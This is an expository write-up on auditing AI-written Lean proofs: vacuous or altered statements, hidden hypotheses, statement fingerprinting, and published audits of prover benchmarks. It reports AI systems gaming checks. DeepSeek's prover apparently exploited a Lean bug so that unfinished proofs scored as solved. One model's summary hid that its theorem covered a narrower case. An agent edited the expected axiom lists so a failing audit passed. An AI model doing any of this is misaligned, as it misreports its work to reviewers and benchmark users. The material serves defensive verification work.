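How much these bugs weaken a clean axiom report depends on where the proof came from. They arise only when a person or AI system constructs an unusual declaration, which there is no reason to do in ordinary mathematical work with standard tactics. A mathematician who used Lean 4.31.0 to check a proof written in good faith has little cause to worry about the Collatz bug, but the risk is much greater if a language model wrote the proof, nobody has read it, and it claims to settle a famous conjecture.

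An auditor should therefore record the Lean version along with the axiom list. Lean 4.31.0 and 4.34.0 use the same message, "does not depend on any axioms", but the 4.34.0 kernel rejects false proofs that the 4.31.0 kernel accepts. For archived proofs from untrusted sources, Brossard recommends rerunning the check at trust level zero with a patched kernel. The auditor should start from the source or an exported proof, not from old compiled files, which the new kernel may import without checking.

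## Theorem statements that were altered or never meant what was claimed

Even a kernel without bugs checks only that a proof proves its stored statement. The statement itself can be worthless, as in this example:

```lean
theorem anything (claim : Prop) (h : False) : claim :=
  h.elim
```

Like the earlier `two_eq_five_if`, this theorem depends on no axioms and is useless, but its conclusion can be anything, such as the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. Such a theorem is *vacuous*, meaning that its hypotheses can never all hold, so it is true whatever its conclusion.

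### Contradictory hypotheses

Contradictory assumptions usually come from two reasonable-looking hypotheses that conflict, and rarely from assuming `False` outright. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from an olympiad problem about increasing numbers arranged in a circle, where the first term follows the last. The Lean version includes that repeated first term at the end of the sequence. One hypothesis makes the whole sequence strictly increasing, and another makes its last term equal to its first. No sequence of two or more terms satisfies both, so Lean would accept a proof of the required inequality that contains no algebra, and would also accept a proof of its negation.

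An AI prover can exploit such a slip without anyone intending it. Ettinger (2026, *Aristotle and axioms*) stated the assumptions of special relativity as Lean axioms, but the AI prover Aristotle rejected the file because of them. Ettinger then replaced every theorem B with "A implies B", where A combined all the assumptions. Aristotle proved the main theorem in about ten lines, where Ettinger's own proof had taken several pages, and soon proved two more. Yury Kudryashov warned that a surprisingly short proof can mean the author forgot a condition. Aaron Liu found a typo that made the assumptions imply that no inertial observers exist. Any theorem about inertial observers was therefore vacuously true, and all three proofs seemed to rely on this. An axiom report would not have listed the faulty assumptions, since they were now hypotheses.

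Programs can check for contradictory hypotheses in two ways. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless proposition and checks whether the finished proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the hypotheses. The review tool in *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the conclusion with `False` and runs nine automatic provers on the result, so it doesn't depend on the original proof.

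The replacement test misses a contradiction that the existing proof does not use, and the automatic provers may not be strong enough to find one. An author can show that the hypotheses are consistent by giving an example that satisfies all of them. In Ettinger's case, the example would have been a model of the assumptions that contains at least one inertial observer.

Mei and Douglas added their test after a failure in their own project, a Lean version of a standard reference work on mathematical functions. For an equation about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, a language model translated the Lean statement back into English, and a second model judged the translation faithful to the source. A review of the proof then showed that two hypotheses, on the completeness and the ordering of the zeros, contradicted each other.

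They now combine language-model review with numerical tests and the vacuity test. On 471 statements from the project, many of them deliberately wrong, the combination accepted 105, of which 5 (4.8%) were incorrect. Of the statements that the language model GPT-5.5 accepted on its own, 15.7% were incorrect. The combination also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, against 17.6% for GPT-5.5, so people have many more false alarms to review.

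### Weaker statements

A theorem can fall short of the intended one without being vacuous. Swapping two quantifiers is enough. She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, present a set of language-model agents that check the proofs in statistics papers with Lean, and one of their test papers contains such a trap. It claims that a single constant `C` bounds the variance `V n p` of a sample proportion by `C / n` for every sample size `n`. Here are two ways to write this:

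```lean
∃ C : ℝ, ∀ n : ℕ, 1 ≤ n → ∀ p : ℝ, V n p ≤ C / n
∀ n : ℕ, 1 ≤ n → ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ p : ℝ, V n p ≤ C / n
```

The upper line matches the paper, and KAPPA's drafting agent chose that order. The lower line allows a different constant for each `n`, so it holds for any quantity that has an upper bound at each sample size, even if the quantity grows with `n`.

An extra hypothesis narrows a theorem in a similar way. When She and Wang gave a paper on forecasting to the same language model without their system, the model reported one theorem as proved in Lean. The paper's theorem covers both `p < q` and `p > q`, but the model's file covered only `p < q`, and its summary did not mention the restriction. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) also lists extra hypotheses, changed quantifiers and weakened conclusions among the signs of an unfaithful statement.

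Some hypotheses don't appear in the text of the theorem at all. As *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains, a Lean theorem normally has its hypotheses in parentheses before the final colon and its conclusion after it. But Lean can also take hypotheses from earlier in the file:

```lean
variable (n : Nat) (low : n < 2) (high : 7 < n)
include low high

theorem surprise : n = 100 := by omega
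```

The `include` line makes Lean add `low` and `high` to the theorems that follow, so the stored type of `surprise` is `∀ (n : Nat), n < 2 → 7 < n → n = 100`, which is vacuous. In a long file, the first two lines could be hundreds of lines above the theorem. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, mentions inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as one of the simplest ways to make a Lean proof look better than it is. `#check surprise` displays the full statement, including both hypotheses.

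### The same words with a different meaning

The meaning of a theorem also depends on the definitions behind its words. Che and colleagues illustrate this with a function that moves a number into the interval from `lo` to `hi`:

```lean
def clamp (lo hi x : ℤ) : ℤ := max lo (min hi x)
def score (x : ℤ) : ℤ := clamp 0 100 x
theorem score_nonneg (x : ℤ) : 0 ≤ score x
```

The example omits the proof of `score_nonneg`. Suppose a colleague changes the body of `clamp` to `min hi (max lo x)`. The two versions agree if `lo` is at most `hi`, but can differ if the interval is empty. For example, `clamp 5 0 7` used to be 5 and is now 0. Every proof in the example file still compiles. The diff shows one changed line, inside `clamp`, although `score_nonneg` and four other theorems depend on it. The five theorems still mean what they should, but somebody has to think about empty intervals to know that.

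Names give no protection, because Lean ignores what a name suggests to a reader. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who claim to have proved something in Lean, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. It also warns against confusing a statement with its proof. For example, this is a valid definition:

```lean
def two_add_two_eq_five : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
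```

It gives a name to a false proposition without proving it. `#print axioms two_add_two_eq_five` reports no axioms, because the definition uses none.

Lean also lets authors introduce notation and change what existing symbols stand for. Someone who replaces the natural numbers or their operations can prove a theorem that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is about something else.

A symbol's meaning can change while its notation stays the same. In a statement containing `x ≤ y`, Lean uses *type classes* to determine which order `≤` refers to. A type class describes an operation or property, and an *instance* supplies it for a particular type. The usual instance for the natural numbers orders them by size, but an author studying divisibility might register another in which `x ≤ y` means that `x` divides `y`. If Lean selects that instance, `∀ n : Nat, n ≤ 0` becomes true, since every natural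 number divides zero.

An edit can also unintentionally change which instance Lean uses. A definition that contains an "if" needs an instance that decides the condition. Che and colleagues found a change to Mathlib that replaced `open Classical in` with `open scoped Classical in` on the line above such a definition. The text of the definition stayed the same, but Lean used a different instance inside it. Twenty-six theorems mention the definition in their statements, and their source text didn't change either. The change was harmless because the old and new definitions are provably equal.

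The Lean Language Reference (versions 4.31.0 and 4.32.0-rc1) recommends special care with custom notation and type classes when readers doubt what a theorem means.

### Open assumptions as hypotheses

Ettinger moved assumptions out of axioms because a tool required it. Other authors have a similar incentive, since a custom axiom fails an axiom audit but the same assumption passes when stated as a hypothesis. Moving an assumption this way can be entirely honest.

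*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) formalizes theorems about when numerical utilities can represent a person's preferences. Some of the proofs rely on large results that the file does not prove. The paper states each of these as a named proposition, called a bridge, and makes it a hypothesis of the theorem that needs it, visible in the theorem's statement. If someone proves a bridge later, the theorem that uses it doesn't have to change. The axiom report shows that the proof makes no further assumptions outside the statement.

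Li and colleagues also constructed an example that violates one of their assumptions but satisfies the other basic conditions. This proves that the assumption does not follow from those conditions, so it is a real assumption of the theory rather than an unfinished proof.

An advantage of declaring assumptions as axioms instead of hypotheses is that `#print axioms` shows which ones each proof uses. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) formalizes arguments for the existence of God in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. It declares the rules that distinguish stronger modal logics from weaker ones as named axioms, so the report shows how strong a logic each proof uses. The paper also restates two results with hypotheses in place of these axioms, and the reports for those versions list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The statements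 still contain the assumptions about the logic, but the report no longer shows which ones each proof uses. In return, the hypotheses make it possible to present a counterexample inside Lean, because the theorem now covers any objects that satisfy them instead of fixed constants.

Assuming an unproved conjecture as a hypothesis becomes misleading when someone advertises the result without mentioning the hypothesis. Suppose an announcement claims a Lean proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, "using only the standard axioms", but the theorem assumes an unproved conjecture that implies it. The axiom report is accurate even though the claim of a proof is false, because the report doesn't list hypotheses. It would have listed the conjecture if it had been declared as an axiom and used in the proof.

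A hypothesis can also appear in the theorem statement under a name that doesn't show how much it assumes. The definition of `Regularity P`, for example, could assume most of what is hard to prove, or even the conclusion itself, although the name suggests a routine technical condition. Readers therefore need to look up the definition of each named hypothesis as well as count the hypotheses.

Li and colleagues call their work "kernel-clean" in the title, which could mislead if quoted alone, but their abstract calls the main theorem conditional. *A Lean 4 Verification Report for Completing the Arakawa–Moreau Conjecture* (2026) is similarly open, naming several mathematical facts that its theorems assume and explaining that `#print axioms` doesn't report them. A fair test of an announcement is whether it mentions every hypothesis that the formal theorem adds to the informal one.

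### What a comparison has to read

If an auditor has a trusted version of a statement, a program can check whether a submission proves the same one. It has to compare the theorem's elaborated type, which is the statement after Lean has expanded the notation, chosen the instances and added the hidden hypotheses. It also has to compare every definition the type depends on, directly or indirectly. The table shows why comparing the theorem's source text instead is unreliable.

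| Change | Theorem's source text | Its elaborated type | Definitions it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the conclusion or a hypothesis | Differs | Differs | May differ |
| A line higher up adds a hypothesis | Same | Differs | May differ |
| The file gives a symbol a new meaning | Same | Differs | May differ |
| Lean chooses another instance in the statement | Same | Differs | May differ |
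| Someone rewrites a definition | Same | Same | Differ |
| Someone adopts new notation with the same meaning | Differs | Same | Same |

A text comparison misses four of the five changes that can alter the meaning, and it raises a false alarm over the new notation. A real example of such a false alarm is a Mathlib update that rewrote statements such as `ContMDiffWithinAt I I' n f s x` as `CMDiffAt[s] n f x`, although the kernel treats the old and new versions as equal.

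Comparing the text of the definitions as well as the theorem catches more alterations, but not all of them. *FATE* (2025), a series of algebra benchmarks, requires a generated solution to contain the original definitions, instances and lemma statements word for word and in order, along with the main theorem. This catches a rewritten definition, but a solution could still add an instance or notation between the copied lines that changes what they mean, unless the benchmark's list of banned keywords prevents it.

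Che and colleagues' tool compares *fingerprints*, short codes that almost certainly change if the data behind them change. In outline:

```text
own(d)  = fingerprint of d's elaborated type,
          and of its body if d is a definition
full(d) = fingerprint of own(d) together with full(u)
          for every u that d's type or definition body uses
```

If someone rewrites `clamp`, its own fingerprint changes. That changes the full fingerprint of `score`, which uses `clamp`, and then the full fingerprint of `score_nonneg`, even though neither of those was edited. The tool finds these dependencies with a graph search like the one behind `#print axioms`, but it ignores the proofs of theorems, because they cannot affect what a statement means. It also requires the same versions of Lean and Mathlib on both sides, so it doesn't have to compare every library definition.

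Before computing a fingerprint, the tool removes trivial differences such as the names of bound variables. If two fingerprints still differ, it can use the kernel to check whether the old and new terms are equal by computation. It treats a timeout as a change, so it still sends the harmless change of instance in Mathlib back to a person for review.

Che and colleagues tested the tool on 229 pairs of successive Mathlib revisions, with 12,898 simulated earlier review decisions. It sent 118 of them back for another review. Every text-based method they tried either missed at least 38 of those 118 or sent back at least 13 times as many decisions. They also ran a language-model agent 344 times on files with protected statements, and no change to a protected statement got through.

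Axiom Math's verifier likewise compares theorem types and the values of definitions with a reference file. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Comparator to check that its Lean proofs neither weaken the statements in its challenge files nor add assumptions.

### Whether the reference is right

A match with the reference statement shows that a submission proves the intended theorem only if the reference states that theorem correctly. If the author of a challenge file states the wrong theorem because they forgot that subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, a submission that proves it will still pass the comparison. Comparing two Lean statements can't detect this error, because the intended claim is in ordinary language or in someone's head.

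Such errors are common. Che and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an AI agent translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% were faithful. Mei and Douglas ran their checks on RLM25, a set of 617 pairs of informal and Lean statements from research formalization projects. They had assumed all the pairs were correct, but after expert review they counted 205 defects. Some defects in the datasets they examined were in the source rather than the translation, so the 205 defects are not all Lean errors.

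When a reference leaves a blank for the answer, a submission can also pass by restating the question. Suppose a problem asks whether the sum of 1/p over the primes p converges, and the theorem states that it converges if and only if `answer` holds, where the submission must define `answer`. If it defines `answer` as "the sum converges", the theorem becomes "the sum converges if and only if the sum converges", which is trivially true. Axiom Math's documentation warns that its verifier does not check the form of an answer, since nobody has a precise rule for what counts as a proper one.

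Che and colleagues' tool can help a reviewer by testing small changes to a statement. For instance, it removed the hypothesis `m ≤ n` from a theorem that `n - m + m = n` for natural numbers. Random testing then found a counterexample, `n = 0` and `m = 1`, so the hypothesis is necessary. In another theorem, the original proof still worked without a hypothesis that was absent from the informal statement. The reviewer in their example rejects that theorem because of the unnecessary hypothesis. On 1,527 statements labelled as faithful or unfaithful, between 88% and 96% of those flagged this way were unfaithful. A statement that is not flagged may still be wrong.

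People who understand both the informal and formal statements still make the final judgment about whether they match. *M2F* (2026), a system that translates textbooks into Lean, uses language models to help sort statements for review but accepts a statement as faithful only after a person has checked it. The paper's stated reason is that a model reviewing another model's work may miss the same errors.

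How hard it is to check that a formal statement matches the claim depends on the claim. Mathlib contains statements of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem that its maintainers have checked, so a proof of either can be compared against a reliable statement. In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary lemma in a preprint is much harder to check, because the average referee will struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem is the same as the written one, even if the author cooperates.

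### How KAPPA audits hypotheses

She and Wang built KAPPA for this harder case, where the reference is a theorem in a statistics paper. One agent drafts a Lean version of the theorem, and another compares the draft with the paper before anyone tries to prove it. KAPPA then records fingerprints of the approved declarations and checks them after the proof to detect any change to the statement.

If a proof relies on a result that the paper cites or never proves, KAPPA makes that result a named hypothesis and labels its source. A theorem with such hypotheses counts as "verified conditionally". A prover may rewrite a step and leave behind a hypothesis that the proof no longer needs, so KAPPA checks which hypotheses the finished proof uses.

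A proof term makes this possible because it introduces each hypothesis as a variable. In the term for `swap_halves`, which begins `fun p q h`, the variable `h` occurs in the part that follows, so the proof uses that hypothesis. KAPPA's script collects this information and sorts the inputs:

| Outside result | How KAPPA treats it |
|---|---|
| A hypothesis that the proof uses mentions it | Lists it as a condition of the theorem |
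| Only unused hypotheses mention it | Lists it as formal, not as a condition |
| KAPPA registered it but the search never reaches it | Flags it for the auditor |

One test paper contains a lemma with a faulty proof, followed by a theorem and a corollary that both cite it. The theorem uses the lemma, so KAPPA verified the theorem only conditionally. The corollary doesn't need the lemma, and the audit found the corresponding hypothesis unused, so KAPPA verified the corollary unconditionally. This is sound because deleting an unused hypothesis leaves a valid proof. An ordinary axiom report could not have distinguished the two results, since KAPPA never states such inputs as axioms.

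The audit cannot detect false or contradictory hypotheses. When a theorem is vacuous because its hypotheses contradict each other, those hypotheses still count as used, because the proof relies on them. KAPPA depends on its reviewers to catch such problems. In one published paper, the reviewing agent rejected a draft partly because an assumed input was false as stated, which would have made the main theorem vacuous. The theorem in another draft covered every process with the properties of a Brownian bridge, a kind of random curve. The final report listed the existence of such a process as something for a person to confirm, because otherwise the theorem would hold vacuously.

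On four test papers with 19 results, 17 of KAPPA's verdicts matched answers written in advance or an alternative those answers allowed. She and Wang then ran it on three published papers whose authors had later issued corrections, using the versions from before the corrections. KAPPA found each published error at the step the correction names. For comparison, they gave the same papers to a language model that had access to Lean but not to KAPPA, and again to the model with no tools:

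| Out of 23 results | KAPPA | Model with Lean | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Lean proof of the paper's own statement, without conditions | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdict rests on a hidden assumption, a narrower statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to an axiom audit. The model with Lean classified most results correctly, but some of its verdicts relied on Lean theorems narrower than those in the paper or on unmentioned assumptions, and an axiom report shows neither. However, in the paper with the fewest results checked unconditionally, the model proved some inputs that KAPPA had deliberately left as conditions.

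These results come from KAPPA's own developers, who ran it once on each paper, used Claude agents to grade the comparison, and then checked the grades themselves. They consider the sample too small to estimate error rates. They also acknowledge that KAPPA relies on language-model reviewers to check that each Lean statement matches the paper, so its report prints the main statements with their places in the paper for a person to compare.

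## What audits have found in AI-written proofs

KAPPA's audit is part of the system that writes the proofs. Elsewhere, people have audited AI-written proofs that a simpler checker had already accepted. The most common fault they found was an unfinished proof that had counted as finished.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing theorems

At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs. It comes in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek reported that the model solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark made largely from school mathematics competitions. The company also claimed that it solved a record 49 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a harder competition for undergraduates.

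Jiang (2025) started a Zulip discussion of these results, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. A day later, Wang Jingting noticed that both sample proofs in an appendix of DeepSeek's paper used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing difficult. This tactic searches the library for lemmas that fit the goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry` so that the author can keep working. Participants then found a third proof of this kind among DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions.

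Lean should have warned about the `sorry`, but DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, which gave no warning for these proofs. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause to two faults that acted together:

1. `apply?` failed to finish the goal and inserted a synthetic `sorry`, the kind that Lean uses after an error. Code that inserts one should log an error first, and `apply?` did not.
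2. The proof also contained an expression whose universe Lean could not determine. In the Putnam proofs this came from `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns a set-theoretic size into a natural number. Lean tried to report an error.
3. Lean hides an error message that contains a synthetic `sorry`, on the assumption that an earlier message has explained the problem. Here there was no earlier message, so the user saw nothing.
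4. The hidden error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem. Lean never reached the step that sends the proof to the kernel, adds the theorem to the environment and warns about `sorry`.

The file compiled without complaint, and the theorem did not exist. Most of the usual checks missed this:

| Check on Lean 4.9.0 | Result for a faulty proof |
|---|---|
| Lean REPL (a program that runs Lean code and returns its messages) | No error and no `sorry` warning |
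| Lean's editor | No error and no `sorry` warning |
| `lake build` | Succeeds |
| lean4checker, which replays compiled declarations | Succeeds, because there is no theorem to replay |
| `#print axioms` with the theorem's name | Reports an unknown constant |
| An autograder that Rob Lewis wrote for students' homework | Reports a missing declaration |
| SafeVerify | Reports a missing theorem |

Rute (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that DeepSeek seemed to have relied on the REPL alone. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that version's checker read Lean's warning messages and that the new version's probably did too.

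An axiom query catches this fault only if the person or script running it treats a missing theorem as a failure. A script that called the older `collect` function directly and looked only for `sorryAx` would get an empty list and pass the proof.

While investigating the miniF2F proof, Zhu found another way to get an empty axiom list. In Lean 4.19.0, a theorem with the same universe problem and a plain `sorry` for its proof was added to the elaborator's copy of the environment but not the kernel's. `#print axioms` found the name in the elaborator's copy, found nothing under it in the kernel's copy, and reported no axioms. Lean 4.18.0 had correctly listed `sorryAx`. This example was the basis for Zhu's warning, in Wieser's discussion of leanchecker, that SafeVerify's axiom search was unreliable. Lean 4.19.0 did print an error for the theorem, so a build would have failed. Zhu therefore suggested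 building the file and looking for errors, then querying the theorem by name.

Kim Morrison classed the 4.9.0 fault as a user-interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. Morrison holds that anyone who runs an AI pipeline or grades homework is responsible for confirming that the declaration is in the environment. That check works regardless of why a theorem is missing, so it would also catch a file that redefines the word `theorem` to do nothing.

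Morrison and Lewis showed this by running the autograder on a small example. It reported "Declaration not found in submission" on Lean 4.9.0 and "Proof contains sorry" on Lean 4.15.0. The results differ because Lean 4.13.0 postponed the universe check, so Lean now adds the theorem and issues the warning. Zhu found a related case that still produced no messages in the Lean releases of May 2025, and Lean's developers fixed it for 4.20.0-rc3.

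### How much the DeepSeek scores changed

DeepSeek had released 439 miniF2F proofs, 217 for the test problems and 222 for the validation set. Auguste Poiroux checked them all on Lean 4.9.0 and at first found nothing wrong, because his tool relied on the same messages as DeepSeek's. Two other participants in Jiang's discussion then ran `#print axioms` on every theorem. Only the `apply?` proof failed. Another ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop but passed on a larger machine.

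The correction therefore lowers the miniF2F validation score by one problem, from 222 to 221 out of 244. The advertised 88.9% is unaffected because it covers only the test set.

These audits had to use the version of Lean that contained the bug. When one participant tried Lean 4.19.0 instead, 73 proofs failed, mostly for unrelated reasons such as renamed library lemmas. Upgrading would have exposed the bad proof but made it hard to find among the dozens of other failures.

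The PutnamBench score was harder to settle because DeepSeek had sent those proofs to the benchmark's maintainer without publishing them. Both known faulty proofs came from the 7-billion-parameter model. One does not compile as printed, apparently because of broken indentation, but it seems to have the same fault as the other. Rute expected the final total to stay close to 49, though in early May 2025 nobody outside DeepSeek could confirm it.

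Participants also disagreed about whether the model had learned to exploit the bug. Zhu first thought it was a coincidence, but changed his mind because the small model used `Cardinal.toNat` in problems that had nothing to do with set theory. DeepSeek had noted this pattern in its paper as peculiar to the small model, without recognizing the problem. Exploitation is plausible because, in reinforcement learning, a faulty proof that passes earns the same reward as a real one. Such exploitation, called *reward hacking*, requires no understanding of Lean's internals.

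### ProofGate's audit of 635 proofs

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu set out to audit every published proof from three provers. Their software checks each proof's axioms, searches for banned tactics, probes the negation of each statement for counterexamples, and scores how well the Lean statement matches the informal problem. It combines the results into a measure called Faithful-Pass.

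The axiom inspection covered 635 miniF2F proofs, using the version of Mathlib that each prover was built for:

| | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Kimina-Prover-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs inspected | 438 | 197 |
| Pass if the list permits compiler axioms | 438 | 197 |
| Pass under the strict list | 438 | 186 |

None of the proofs used `sorry`. The eleven Kimina proofs that fail under the strict list all use `native_decide`. They are not fakes, but accepting them requires trusting Lean's compiler. If each of the eleven solves a different problem among the 244 in the test set, switching to the strict list lowers Kimina's score from 80.7% to 76.2%, a far larger change than the DeepSeek bug caused on miniF2F.

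ProofGate reported a 100% pass rate for DeepSeek, despite three faulty DeepSeek proofs from 2025. Two of these were PutnamBench proofs, which ProofGate did not cover. The third was in the miniF2F release, but DeepSeek released 439 proofs and ProofGate counted 438. Most likely, the faulty theorem never entered the environment, so it produced no axiom report and was not counted. The 100% would then be the pass rate among theorems that did enter the environment, and a stricter count would be 438 out of 439. But the omitted proof may instead be the one that needs so much memory, in which case the faulty proof was among the 438 that passed. An audit should start from the list of problems reported as solved and account for each one.

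The alignment score flagged 15.2% of the statements in DeepSeek's miniF2F test results as poor matches for the informal problems. Yang and colleagues note that this is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert annotation from a project called ReForm. The similar rates don't show that the score and the experts flagged the same statements. The figure is also more a measure of the benchmark than of the prover, since DeepSeek's model did not write the statements. Still, it suggests that mismatched statements are much more common in these results than unexpected axioms. The abstract gives no figures for the tactic search or the counterexample probe.

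The third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, could not be audited because its published miniF2F "proofs" were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. The prover's scores may still be correct, but nobody can confirm them from the release.

### Unfinished proofs in PutnamBench scores

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, August 2026) reports an audit of proofs generated for the paper. The proofs came from small versions of the same three provers, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, run on miniF2F, PutnamBench and two physics benchmarks. The paper compares two methods. In whole-proof sampling, the model writes many complete proofs. In the paper's own tree search, the model proposes intermediate steps in plain language, attempts proofs based on them, and spends more effort on the steps that score well.

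A server compiled each proof on Lean 4.15.0 and scanned it for `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang then added a `#print axioms` command to every proof that passed, on every benchmark, and recompiled it. They removed a proof from the score only if its axioms included `sorryAx`. If the proof also contained a construction known from the DeepSeek case, they deleted that construction and confirmed that the rest no longer compiled.

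Only DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had accepted proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, and only on PutnamBench, which has 659 problems:

| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Whole proofs, 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

The audit found that, with tree search, DeepSeek's model solved fewer problems than Goedel's at both budgets (16 to 26 and 25 to 36). Before the audit, it had appeared to solve more (27 to 26 and 44 to 36). Increasing the number of whole-proof attempts from 32 to 128 solved one more problem by the audited count, compared with five by the original count.

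Tree search still solves more problems than whole-proof sampling after the audit, but it also produced more unfinished proofs, possibly because it rewards steps whose proofs pass the server's check. When the server accepts a fake proof, the search then makes more attempts in the same part of the tree. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the counts to the search procedure, and they ran PutnamBench only once for each setting, so the experiment can't show whether this explanation is right.

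One example is a proof for `putnam_1997_b5`, a problem about remainders of repeated powers of two. It is structured as a proof by induction, with a base case, an inductive step and a conclusion. The inductive step tries several automatic tactics and, when they fail, falls back on `apply?`. The axiom report lists `sorryAx` alongside the three standard axioms.

Vamshi and Yang's results suggest a different explanation from the one they give, which is that the Lean 4.9.0 bug persists in 4.15.0. Under the old bug, the theorem would be missing and `#print axioms` would report an unknown constant. Here the theorem exists and the report lists `sorryAx`, which is how Zhu and Morrison describe Lean's behaviour since the fix. Morrison's test on 4.15.0 also produced the usual warning about `sorry`. The server's scan is more likely at fault. Vamshi and Yang describe it as a search for the word `sorry`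 in the source, and `apply?` does not add that word there. It's unclear why Lean's warning did not lead the server to reject the proofs, since the software they used, the Kimina Lean Server, had correctly marked one of DeepSeek's sample proofs as incomplete in 2025.

Whatever the cause, an ordinary axiom query found every unfinished proof that the scan had missed. In this experiment, up to 44% of a published score depended on running the query, which takes one extra line and a second compilation per accepted proof.

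### An agent that edited the expected list

The benchmark provers could only submit proofs, but in a larger project AI agents may also edit the files that contain the audit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* documents a case where an agent edited them.

The project formalized a key step in the proof of MIP\* = RE, a theorem about what a verifier can learn by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days, while people set goals, resolved discrepancies with the published proof and reviewed the final statements. The agents submitted their work as pull requests, and a build compiled each one and ran an axiom audit.

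The project added this audit after an early mistake. On April 15, 2026, the team merged a theorem from classical complexity theory whose proof was `sorry`. An automated issue tracker flagged the dependence on `sorryAx`, and the team reverted the change the same day. The next day, the team made the unproved result an explicit hypothesis of the theorems that needed it and introduced the audit. The repair was honest, and the final main theorem does not use the classical result, but the axiom audit would have produced the same output if the team had been trying to hide the gap.

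The audit compared the axioms of selected theorems with expected lists stored in a Lean file. On May 20, the check failed because the theorem `selfImprovement` depended on a helper lemma that still contained a `sorry`. During an automated repair session, an agent made the check pass without proving anything, by adding the `sorry` axiom to two of the expected lists.

A review found the edit fourteen minutes later. The next repair restored both lists to the standard axioms and proved the helper lemma. The team merged the pull request later that day with the strict check in place, so the weakened audit never reached the main branch. According to the paper, this was the only recorded case of an agent relaxing the lists.

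The agent may not have been hiding anything, since the project already had an open issue for the missing proof. An agent asked to make a failing build pass can either complete the work or change the test. The project protected some of its rules against such changes. For example, automated reviewers read their instructions from the main branch, so an agent could not rewrite the instructions for its own review. But the build read the expected axiom lists from the branch under review, so an agent could edit them. Keeping the lists outside the submission would have made the edit ineffective.

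Proof gaps that agents had moved into theorem statements lasted much longer. On April 29 the project contained only one visible `sorry`, in the main theorem, but 114 of its 283 target declarations were still incomplete. Some theorems assumed the results they were supposed to prove, either as hypotheses or as fields of a data structure that the user had to supply. One early version of the main theorem took its own conclusion as an input. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of visible `sorry`s rose from one to ten, and the agents closed the last one on May 23.

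The team later measured this problem by running a script over old versions of the repository. The script looked for names such as `Bridge` and `Assumptions` that agents tended to give to unproved inputs. The number of flagged declarations peaked at 63 on May 6 and fell to zero on May 11, the day the script became a compulsory check. One package of assumptions behind `selfImprovement` had gone unreported for 31 days, whereas the edited axiom lists were reported after 14 minutes.

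### From benchmark provers to stronger systems

The share of unfinished proofs varied too widely across these audits to give a general error rate for AI-written proofs. It was 1 of 439 in DeepSeek's miniF2F release and 19 of 44 in one PutnamBench run. Difficulty probably explains part of the gap. A model finds few real proofs on hard problems, so any shortcuts the checker accepts make up a larger share of its apparent successes. Training matters too, since the Goedel and Kimina models produced no accepted proofs that used `sorryAx` on the same problems and server.

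The results support running an axiom query on every proof before reporting a score, and treating a missing theorem as a failure. Those two steps would have caught every unfinished proof that the audits of DeepSeek's models found, and they take much less work than correcting a published result.

Stronger systems may fail in other ways. The benchmark provers received a fixed statement, returned a proof and could not change the checker, whereas the agents in the MIP\* = RE project wrote their own definitions and intermediate statements and could edit the audit. Most of the shortcuts recorded in that project were in the statements, where an axiom query does not detect them. One edited list in one closely supervised project is weak evidence of how often other agents would do the same, especially where nobody reviews their changes within minutes.

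The audits also don't rule out that these provers exploited a kernel bug. They relied mainly on Lean's axiom search, which reported nothing for the Collatz "disproof". SafeVerify replayed DeepSeek's 438 valid miniF2F proofs, but it used the kernel from Lean 4.9.0, which still had the Collatz bug. However, a small model from 2025 is unlikely to have found such an exploit by accident.

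## Checks that cover what the axiom list cannot show

Many of the faults in the previous sections leave the axiom list unchanged, so auditors also need other tools. For Lean, the main ones are lean4checker, which rechecks compiled proofs with the kernel, and SafeVerify and Comparator, which also compare the result with a trusted statement.

### lean4checker

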